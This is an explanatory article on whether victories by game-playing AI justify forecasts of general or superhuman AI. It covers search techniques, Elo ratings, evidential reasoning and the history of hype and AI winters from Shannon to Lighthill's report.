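# From Game-Playing AI to Superintelligence: The Dispute over Extrapolation and Hype

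## What it means to argue from games to superintelligence

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to play games such as chess, Go, poker, quiz shows and video games. Researchers took it up in the field's first years because games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and because people need intelligence to play them well. When programs have beaten the best human players, some observers have taken it as a sign that general or even superhuman machine intelligence is near. Others have replied that games are too narrow to support that conclusion, and that such claims attract funding and raise expectations that the field cannot meet.

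People in this dispute often misunderstand each other because they base different arguments on the same match result. Telling those arguments apart requires some vocabulary and a rough idea of how the programs work.

### Superintelligence, AGI and narrow AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, as the weekly online *Superintelligence Reading Group* quoted it in 2014. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had earlier defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do far worse than a single person at many tasks, such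 as holding a conversation.

The definition of superintelligence requires breadth because a pocket calculator would otherwise qualify. Computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess, as Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture at Gresham College.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. People still disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter requires systems to outperform humans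 at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either. Whether a forecast of "AGI within 20 years" comes true can therefore depend on the definition used.

A narrow AI system performs one task or a small family of tasks. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid by performance and generality. In the narrow column, it places Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. The next level, for systems that outperform every human, includes the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Superintelligence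 is at that same level in the general column. Games research has made a lot of progress in the narrow column, and the dispute is about what that progress implies for the general one.

### How a program plays a board game

In chess, checkers and Go, two players take turns and both see the whole board. A program can therefore list its legal moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. These moves form a tree of positions with the current one at its root. In game-tree search, the program chooses a move by exploring this tree and evaluating the positions it reaches.

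The classic rule for choosing a move is minimax. The program scores every position at the end of the tree, with higher scores for positions that are better for the program, and then works backwards. Each earlier position takes the highest score among the positions that can follow it if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is, because minimax assumes the opponent will choose the move worst for the program.

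In *Learning to Play*, the computer scientist Aske Plaat (2026) gives an example in which a program chooses between moves A, B and C, and its opponent has three possible replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 6, 1 and 2 to the program, the replies to B to 3, 4 and 2, and the replies to C to 1, 6 and 5. A sensible opponent would pick the reply that is worst for the program, leaving it with 1 after A, 2 after B and 1 after C. So the program plays B, even though A and C could each lead to a position worth 6.

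In tic-tac-toe a program can follow every line to the end of the game. In chess it cannot. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess assumed about 30 legal moves at each turn and 40 moves a side, in the summary that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives, and 30 multiplied by itself 80 times is about 10^118. The program has to stop early and estimate. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, which in the classical design is a weighted sum:

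h(s) = c₁ × f₁(s) + c₂ × f₂(s) + … + cₙ × fₙ(s)

Here, s is the position, each f measures one feature of it, such as the balance of pieces, the number of legal moves or the safety of the king, and each c is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. In most chess programs of this kind, people picked the features and tuned the weights by hand, and the Deep Blue team spent years on it. This knowledge does not carry over to other games. Plaat remarks that a line of code valuing a queen at 900 points is no use in checkers, which has no queens.

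How far ahead the program can look depends on the branching factor, the number of legal moves in a typical position. With a branching factor of w, looking d moves ahead means examining about w^d positions (counting each player's move separately). The first and last columns of figures below are Plaat's estimates, and the middle one is calculated from the first.

| Game | Legal moves in a typical position | Positions four moves ahead | Possible positions in the whole game |
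|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 3 | 81 | 10^18 |
| Othello | 10 | 10,000 | 10^28 |
| Chess | 35 | 1.5 million | 10^47 |
| Shogi | 92 | 72 million | 10^71 |
| Go | 250 | 3.9 billion | 10^170 |

*Research Re* (2024), a thesis from the 1990s, calculates how deep a chess program can search if it evaluates a million positions a second, which was fast at the time. At the tournament rate of 40 moves in two hours, plain minimax reaches a depth of five or six moves. By the same arithmetic, a Go program would reach a depth of slightly more than three.

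Programs search more efficiently with alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the answer. In Plaat's small tree, the program has already calculated that B is worth 2 when it reaches C. The first reply it examines there leads to a 1, so C can be worth at most 1, and the program skips the other two replies. At best, pruning cuts a million final positions to about a thousand, the square root, which doubles the depth the program can reach in the same time.

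Go was so hard because it combined a huge tree with the lack of any quick, reliable way to tell who stood better. A large branching factor alone does not make a game that hard. Backgammon has about as many options per turn as Go, by Plaat's count, yet TD-Gammon, a program with a small neural network for its evaluation function, reached world-champion level.

### Four uses of a game result

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is superintelligence here already*, notes that AlphaZero quickly reached "superintelligent levels with no human intervention" in three games, and concludes that AI has already far surpassed human intelligence. It argues from how well AlphaZero plays, how it learned and how quickly it learned. These three arguments need different evidence and fail for different reasons.

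The argument from level holds that if a program beats champions, general ability must be near. This is reasonable when applied to people, since someone who plays chess brilliantly can also cook, read and hold down a job. Plaat thinks this reasoning explains much of the publicity around game victories, because people see a machine do what only a very clever person could do and assume it will do as well elsewhere. The history of chess programs is evidence against the argument. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, recall that researchers once expected serious progress on chess to yield techniques for real-world problems, and they conclude "well, no". That is a little harsh, since much of what worked in checkers also worked in chess and shogi. But even in Go, another board game, those techniques reached only amateur strength.

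The argument from method is that if one training procedure works for many games, it may also work for tasks other than games. Deep Blue's makers supplied most of its chess knowledge. Later programs relied on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward such as winning, and often on self-play, in which the program trains by playing against itself. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* uses this difference in training to distinguish the newer agents from Deep Blue and from Watson, IBM's quiz-show machine.

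AlphaZero's training procedure was general across chess, shogi and Go, but the trained players were not, because DeepMind trained a separate one for each game. Transfer, which means using what a system learned on one task to do better on a different one, is a further achievement. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes AlphaZero as narrow because it lacks transfer. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), discussing the same program, speaks of "remarkable steps" towards general AI but adds that AGI was still a long way off.

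There is a formal way to give credit for breadth. Schaul and his co-authors start from a measure of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which an agent π might have to act. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. A player that is perfect at chess and helpless at everything else earns reward in only one term of the sum. Nobody can compute K in general, so Schaul and colleagues suggest a practical version that draws many games at random from a game description language, gives the agent a fixed amount of time and lets it practise before its score counts. On this view, games are a fair test of generality if the test uses a great many of them.

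The argument from speed is based on how quickly a program passed through the human range, from beginner to champion. If it took days, AI may pass through the human range similarly fast in other skills. This argument is useful to people who expect a discontinuity, a jump in performance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. It is also useful to those who expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence driven by AI improving AI (its fast, local form is nicknamed "foom").

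Measuring speed takes a scale, and in many games that scale is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It turns a difference in rating points, d, into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player rated 100 points above the opponent should take 64% of the points, since 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) is about 0.64. A player 400 points ahead should take 91%. Plaat puts a chess beginner at around 800, a mid-level player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. A program that improves by 100 points a year would need 16 years to go from beginner to professional.

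A rating describes results against other players of one game, so 100 points at Go cannot be converted into any amount of skill at law or biology. The speed of progress also depends on where the measurement starts. A training run may last days, but Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo. People can also believe in fast progress past the human level for reasons that have nothing to do with games. When members of the *Superintelligence Reading Group* discussed whether engineers could make AI stop at human level, one answered that anybody who knew enough to get there would probably know enough to keep going.

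Finally, a writer may use a game only as an illustration. A person playing a modern chess engine can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it, because anyone who could predict the engine's moves could play as well as the engine. This conveys something of what it would be like to face a much abler opponent, but it does not imply that such an opponent will ever exist outside chess, or when. Objecting that chess is narrow rebuts the argument from level, which the writer has not made. A better objection is that chess rewards greater skill more than some contests do. A perfect tic-tac-toe player cannot beat a careful ten-year-old, and the illustration does not show which real contests reward skill as chess does.

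### How much a win should change a forecast

The arguments from level, method and speed all treat a game result as evidence. The standard measure of the strength of evidence in probability theory is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds.

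Suppose someone gives "AGI within 20 years" a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then a program beats the world champion at some game. If the likelihood ratio for that win is 2, the odds become 2 to 9, and the probability rises to 2/11, about 18%. If the ratio is 1.1, the odds become 1.1 to 9, and the probability rises only to about 11%.

One person might think the win was 60% likely if AGI is coming within 20 years and 30% likely if it is not, a ratio of 2, perhaps because the program needed ingredients that AGI will need too. Another might put those figures at 55% and 50%, a ratio of 1.1, because they think faster chips and hard work on that one game would have produced the win in either case. The two can agree on every fact about the match and still disagree about the size of the ratio.

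A surprising event should change a forecast only if its probability differs between the two hypotheses. Experts in computer games had expected a victory like AlphaGo's to be at least ten years away, but if it was equally surprising under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody's forecast should change. Even a large ratio can leave a conclusion improbable if it was improbable enough to begin with. The Reading Group's example is an email announcing that you have won a car. You would almost certainly get such an email if you had won one, and any given spam email is unlikely to make that claim. But spam is so much more common than car prizes that you have probably won nothing.

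The same arithmetic applies to failures. With the 60% and 30% above, a failure to win would have had a ratio of 40/70 and should have lowered the forecast from 10% to about 6%. Someone who would have ignored the failure can't consistently raise the forecast by the full amount after the win.

Three wins with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 8 and raise a 10% probability to 47%, but only if each win is independent evidence. If all three have the same cause, such as cheaper computing, the later wins add much less.

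### Hype, AI winters and the AI effect

Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract attention, money or staff. In the terms above, people who hype a technology present a ratio of 1.1 as 2 or 10, and they often gain from doing so.

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations. Many researchers around the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, predicted human-level machines within 20 years. According to Plaat, funding later almost disappeared, and a second round of inflated hopes, about expert systems, ended in a second winter. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* points out that researchers in the symbolic tradition often use the term for the late 1980s, when neural network research was recovering from its own lean years in the 1970s.

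The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Schaul and his co-authors list arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as former marks of human intelligence that people stopped using after machines got better at them. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting in the same way.

The AI effect is the sceptic's counterpart to hype, which leads enthusiasts to set the likelihood ratio too high. A sceptic may say before the match that winning would take real intelligence, then say afterwards that it was only calculation. That amounts to lowering the ratio after seeing the result, and a person who does it every time can never learn anything from a machine's success. Burnell and colleagues seem to have both errors in mind when they write that today's AI tools are often "underestimated or overhyped".

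The sceptic has a partial defence. Sometimes a match, or the technical paper that follows it, shows that a game needed less than people had supposed. If a program wins at chess by searching a tree with a hand-tuned evaluation function, we learn something about chess as well as about machines, and it is reasonable to think less of chess as a test. But this defence covers only what people learned from how the program worked, so it doesn't help a sceptic who would have thought less of the game whatever the method.

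## 1950 to 1972: chess as a test of thinking

Two of the arguments described above, from level and from method, appear in the first published article on programming a computer to play chess, Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon admitted that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance", but he argued from method, hoping that a solution would act as a wedge for attacking more important problems. His examples included machines that would route telephone calls, translate languages, make simplified military decisions and orchestrate melodies, all of which he thought possible in the immediate future.

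Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess: its rules and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, its discrete moves suit a digital computer, and people generally think that playing it well requires thinking. He described the AI effect before anyone had a working chess program, arguing from the fourth reason that a good program would force us either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what we mean by "thinking".

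Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, shared this interest. In 1947 he designed a chess program and tested it by acting as the computer himself, with pencil and paper, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*. He was less sure than Shannon that chess was the place to begin. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he noted that many people favoured starting with an abstract activity like chess. He wrote that one could equally give a machine the best available sense organs and teach it English, and he recommended trying both approaches.

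The founders of AI mostly took the first route. According to the Computer History Museum, they had inherited a philosophical tradition that treated logic and problem-solving as more central to intelligence than bodily, emotional and social skills. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

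Researchers also had more mundane reasons for choosing chess. Checkers, Nim and Go have clear rules too, but chess came with a standard notation, a huge archive of recorded games, a rating system and a circuit of tournaments, as the historian Ensmenger (2011) points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*. Many of the mathematicians involved, including Turing and Shannon, were keen players. Employers even looked for chess players when they hired programmers.

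### Shannon's two strategies

Shannon first showed that a computer could not play perfect chess by calculating every variation. He estimated that a 40-move game has about 10^120 variations. This is higher than the 10^118 given earlier because he rounded 30 × 30 up to 1,000. He wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need "over 10^90 years" to choose its first move, but his figures give about 10^106 years.

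Shannon's example of an evaluation function gives a player 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for each bishop or knight and 1 for each pawn. It adds a tenth of a point for each legal move the player has and subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn. The king counts for 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. The value of the position is White's total minus Black's.

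Shannon then described two ways of using such a function. A "type A" program examines every variation to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a microsecond each. The program would also play badly, because a fixed depth can end in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White captures a queen, the function scores White as a queen ahead, even though Black is about to take one back.

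A "type B" program follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, until the position is quiet, and uses a second function to choose which moves are worth exploring. This is closer to how people play. Shannon cited an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud. One master examined 44 positions across 16 variations.

Shannon expected type B to play a fairly strong game. He thought its main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. A higher-level program might adjust the evaluation function's weights based on the results of past games, but he doubted that any method he knew of was practical.

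### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, got something similar to work in checkers. His program searched a tree of moves to a depth that varied with the position, then scored the final positions with a weighted sum of features. It learned partly by storing positions with the scores that search had given them. When a stored position turned up at the edge of a later search, its score in effect extended that search further ahead. The program also learned by adjusting its weights. A score from searching several moves ahead is usually more reliable than one from evaluating the position directly, so when the two differed, the program shifted its weights to bring the direct score closer to the searched one. It could do this while playing against another version of itself, an early case of self-play.

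*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reported that Samuel's checkers program played "a fairly interesting game" by 1955 and that a later version beat a former Connecticut checkers champion. The program adjusted its own weights by a procedure that was not specific to checkers, so its success supports the argument from method better than the success of a program with hand-set weights would. But Samuel supplied the features, so the program could learn how much each one mattered but could not add new ones. Checkers is also relatively easy to search, because forced captures and blocked pieces limit the available moves. According to Dreyfus, a program could look as many as twenty moves ahead.

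### Simon and Newell's predictions

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a banquet talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his collaborator at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He also forecast AGI without giving a date, saying that in a "visible future" these machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

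Simon had little evidence, and warned his audience that examples were "still very few". The passages reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) mention a program that learned to tell two printed characters apart, a program that proved theorems in logic, a computer that designed small electric motors, another that composed music, and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon and Newell based four predictions for the next ten years on these examples and the speed of research.

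Newell and Simon forecast that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. According to Dreyfus, a ten-year-old novice beat their own chess program in 35 moves in October 1960. In 1967 the best programs still played at amateur level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost forty years after the forecast, in a match that was not for the title.

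**A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.** No program had done so by 1967. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, which he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the first known version of the proof is attributed to Pappus, around AD 300. A better candidate came in 1996, when an automated theorem prover settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra open since the 1930s. The importance of that result is debatable, but by 2026 AI systems had proved theorems of undisputed importance, so the prediction came true decades late.

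**A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.** Simon already had a "competent judge" who found the output of the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois aesthetically interesting. Critics in general had not accepted computer music to that degree by 1967. Nobody can firmly date when the prediction came true, if it has, because it does not specify which critics or how much value is considerable.

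The prediction that most psychological theories would be computer programs, or descriptions in words of what such programs are like, had not come true by 1967 and still has not. Psychologists did start describing memory and attention as information processing, and a generous judge might count some of those theories as descriptions of programs, but most theories in psychology are neither.

None of the four predictions came true by the deadline. Conversable Economist suggests that the people with the most imagination and expertise may be so excited by advances that they understate the difficulties, but adds that overoptimism in 1957 does not prove that similar optimism today is unfounded. Simon and Newell also had no measured trend to extrapolate, only a handful of first successes on different tasks, and the speed at which first successes arrive is a poor guide to how long the remaining work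 will take.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good made a larger claim a few years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument for an intelligence explosion that people still cite. In the wording collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
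2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good's conclusion depended on the machine being docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition some quotations leave out. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer, included the condition in his essay *Technological Singularity* but objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

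None of the five steps depends on games. The first is a definition that covers all intellectual activities, and a program that beats everyone at chess satisfies it for only one. The second is hard to deny. The third is plausible for at least one round, because a much better designer should be able to improve on the best machine people can build. The weak point is between the third step and the fourth. An explosion requires many rounds of improvement in quick succession, which will not happen if each round gets harder faster than the designers get better. The five steps do not rule this out, and a chess result would not help to settle it.

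A game result could bear on the separate question of whether and when anyone will build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen within the twentieth century, but it did not. He thought the designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and that the machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He did not expect chess programs to lead to it. People can therefore reject every inference from chess and still accept Good's argument, or the reverse.

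### Dreyfus and the first step

RAND hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate its work on AI. According to Brey (2001), RAND released his report despite vigorous criticism from Newell and Simon. The report was the first detailed critique of the field.

Dreyfus surveyed game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition, and in most of them he found dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Translation cost the most. Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries, and five US government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good automatic translation. In chess, a Los Alamos program beat a beginner on a reduced board in 1956. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines could now play on a full board, though poorly.

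Dreyfus thought researchers were mistaking success on easy cases for a first step towards the goal. Two of them had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". He replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He later credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation. Dreyfus's 2012 paper *A History of First Step Fallacies* described Bar-Hillel's "first step fallacy" as the assumption that a limited early success is a valid basis for predicting that the whole project will succeed.

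This objection implies that an early success is almost no evidence that the project will succeed if it would have come just as easily had the hard part been unsolvable. The project may still succeed, since some first steps do lead to the goal. Judging whether an early success is evidence requires an account of what the hard part is, and Dreyfus offered one.

Dreyfus began his account of chess with a player who thought aloud: "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". The player started working through moves only after noticing this. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through moves "counting out", which computers can do. He argued that people zero in without checking the pieces one by one, because the whole board influences what looks interesting while remaining at the fringe of their attention. He also argued that people can leave a word like "danger" partly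 undefined and sharpen it as the position requires, but a programmer has to define it in advance. The definition will mention things like forced mates and who has the initiative, which themselves depend on which pieces are in danger.

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas:

| Area | Games | Other examples | What a digital computer could do, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|---|
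| Associationistic | Naming countries by their first and last letters | Word-by-word translation | Simulate it |
| Non-formal | Riddles | Translating and understanding ordinary language | Nothing |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, Nim, checkers | Proofs in decidable mathematics | Simulate it |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go | Recognizing complex patterns in noise | A small part of it |

The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, answered in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He called Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess "nothing but muddle". He also accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm might work as a reason to believe that none could.

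Papert's complaint turned out to be right about chess. Dreyfus conceded that chess differed from checkers only in degree, but claimed that this became a difference in kind in practice because the tree of possible moves grows exponentially. Later machines beat the best players mainly by counting out moves, so fast that they did not need to zero in on promising ones. Digital computers have since also learned to translate ordinary language, which he had said they could not do at all. He was closer to the truth about the programs of his own day, which did not lead to good translation. The neural networks that eventually translated well are closer to the machine he had asked for, quoting Shannon, which would work with patterns and vague similarities.

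### Mac Hack, and a bet

In 1967 Mac Hack, written by Richard Greenblatt and others at MIT, became the first program to beat a person in official tournament play. AI researchers then arranged for it to play Dreyfus, who had never claimed to be a strong player, and it beat him soundly. An AI newsletter reported the result under a headline to the effect that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Researchers widely used the episode to deflect criticism of the field.

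Ensmenger calls the loss to Mac Hack irrelevant to Dreyfus's larger critique, and that is mostly correct. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He was describing the programs of the time, and Mac Hack's results meant that this was no longer true. They also weakened his claim that computer chess had stagnated, although the tournament win was better evidence of progress than the game against Dreyfus. But he had not said that a computer would never beat a weak player. One would expect a program to beat amateurs whether or not the limits he described were real, so the game was little evidence either way. It had no bearing on whether success at chess is a step towards general intelligence. However, Dreyfus had himself made much of one program's loss to a ten-year-old, so he was poorly placed to object that his opponents were making too much of a single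 game.

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The bet was a clearer test than Simon and Newell's prediction about music because it named the opponent, the contest and the deadline, and both sides had money on it. In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the time, and won by 3½ points to 1½.

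Levy was right about the date, but he lost a game, and the programs kept improving. In 1988 the computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament. The following year McCarthy remarked that a program might beat the world champion in 1992. He was five years too early, whereas Simon and Newell had been almost thirty years too early. The improvement is smaller in proportion, since McCarthy suggested three years and it took eight, while Simon and Newell predicted ten and it took forty. But McCarthy was guessing from a long record of programs beating stronger and stronger human players, which nobody had in 1957.

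### The fruit fly

McCarthy made that remark in a talk about the saying that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI, published as McCarthy (1989) in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*. Geneticists study *Drosophila*, a fruit fly, because it breeds in two weeks and thousands fit in a bottle. McCarthy credited the saying to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it in the mid-1960s to answer physicists who complained that he was using their computer time for chess. People had urged McCarthy, too, to work on something practical, which he compared to telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 to study elephants because they are more useful than flies.

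The comparison justifies chess as a research tool. Geneticists did not study flies to get better flies, and on this view a winning program is worth little unless researchers learn something from it that applies elsewhere. McCarthy thought computer chess had largely failed by this standard. After Deep Blue's victory, he wrote in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing flies. They would have produced a little science, but mostly "very fast fruit flies".

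McCarthy gave examples of what had been lost. Early programs selected promising moves, as Shannon's type B did, but they sometimes discarded good ones. Around 1969 programmers dropped this selection and relied on faster computers to examine every move. The programs became stronger, and nobody had to work out how people select moves. People also divide a position into parts, analyse each, and then consider how they interact. McCarthy proposed imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought humans would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, while programs of the existing kind could no longer search deeply.

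Shannon had preferred type B, but according to Ensmenger, type A won because minimax was easy to program, even on very small machines, and people could change one part without breaking the rest. Faster computers also made the programs stronger without any new ideas, and tournaments rewarded that kind of improvement. After a program built on minimax and alpha-beta pruning won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives. Ensmenger writes that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared," and concludes that chess drew researchers away from more general methods and produced little theory.

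The first half of that conclusion is hard to test, because nobody knows what those researchers would have done instead. Translation was a much more practical problem than chess, and work on it in the same years went badly. Chess itself also didn't prevent people from doing general work. In 1968 McCarthy's student Barbara Huberman (later Barbara Liskov) wrote an endgame program that followed chess books in judging whether one position was better or worse than another, instead of scoring each one independently. McCarthy considered this sort of comparison an important feature of human intelligence, though it did not win tournaments.

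Tournament wins also gave the field regular, public evidence of progress at a time when much of its other work was failing. Ensmenger thinks this evidence became especially valuable after the Lighthill report, a harsh review of AI commissioned by a British research council, led to funding cuts. Chess research that won no tournaments was harder to justify to funders. In the 1970s, McCarthy tried to persuade a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to pattern recognition in general. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support.

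## 1966 to 1993: two funding collapses and the part hype played

Histories of AI usually blame its two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, on researchers who promised too much. Reports and speeches from the time partly support this, but funders also cut AI for reasons that had little to do with promises. The larger collapse followed a boom that was not based on games.

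### ALPAC and machine translation

By the early 1960s, US agencies had paid for about a decade of research on machine translation, mostly from Russian. In 1964, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of three of these agencies, to advise them on whether to keep funding the research. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

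ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put total spending at $19.8 million. The Department of Defense had paid $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. The Foundation's grants alone had gone to 13 research groups. Hutchins thinks American research on translation received only $12–13 million. The report's total includes $1.4 million for work at the University of Pennsylvania that was not directly about translation, and perhaps two thirds of the Air Force's share went on computer equipment.

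ALPAC found that no program had translated general scientific text without human correction. A group at Georgetown University had tried for eight years and then turned to human editors, which made its translations slower and more expensive than ordinary human translation. In one test, people reading raw machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine output, while human contractors charged $33. Translators were not scarce either. About 500 had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

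The committee printed some recent machine output next to sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM. The older sentences were easier to read, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins considers the comparison unfair because the 1954 program only had to handle a small set of sentences chosen for it, while the later programs worked on text that nobody had prepared. That is a fair defence of the later programs, but it also explains how the demonstration, a good example of Bar-Hillel's first step fallacy, had misled people.

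ALPAC considered two possible reasons to fund such work: scientific interest, and a clear prospect of saving money or meeting a practical need. It judged machine translation by the second because that was mostly why the agencies had funded it. So the early promises mattered because they set the standard the research later failed to meet. But the research could have failed to meet it even if nobody had exaggerated, because human translators were cheap and plentiful.

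The committee wanted some funding to continue, and its chairman recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. The published report opens with this recommendation because some people feared that agencies would otherwise end that research too. According to Hutchins, substantial US funding for machine translation then stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects. ALPAC sped up a decline that had already begun. Some projects had ended before the report, including those at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962, and Georgetown had received no money after 1963. Others continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

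### Lighthill's report

The British report covered AI more broadly, including games. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked for it to help the council decide on grant applications. James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

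Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed text or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and mind. He thought both had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. Category B, which he called "building robots", was supposed to link the other two, but he thought it was failing. It included programs that played chess or moved blocks on an imaginary table.

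His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine facts grows much faster than the number of facts. Ten facts make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, but a thousand facts make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A program that must search these combinations soon runs out of time, and a faster computer doesn't help much. The same problem limits how far ahead a chess program can search.

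Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular problem. He therefore doubted that success on one problem would lead to general methods.

Lighthill suggested chess as a test of his own view against the much more optimistic one. Chess has so many possible positions that a computer's speed would not necessarily decide the outcome, and computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into chess programs because a spectacular win would help them sell machines. After 25 years, the best programs played like "county club players in England", and masters beat them easily. Lighthill wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human", crediting even this success to the people who had designed the evaluation functions.

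Lighthill used this evidence unevenly. He counted the chess programs' weakness against general AI but credited any strength they had to people. By that reasoning, even a world champion program with a hand-made evaluation function should not have impressed him. A program that had learned to play well might have, but he noted that nobody at the time considered learning programs applicable to computer chess.

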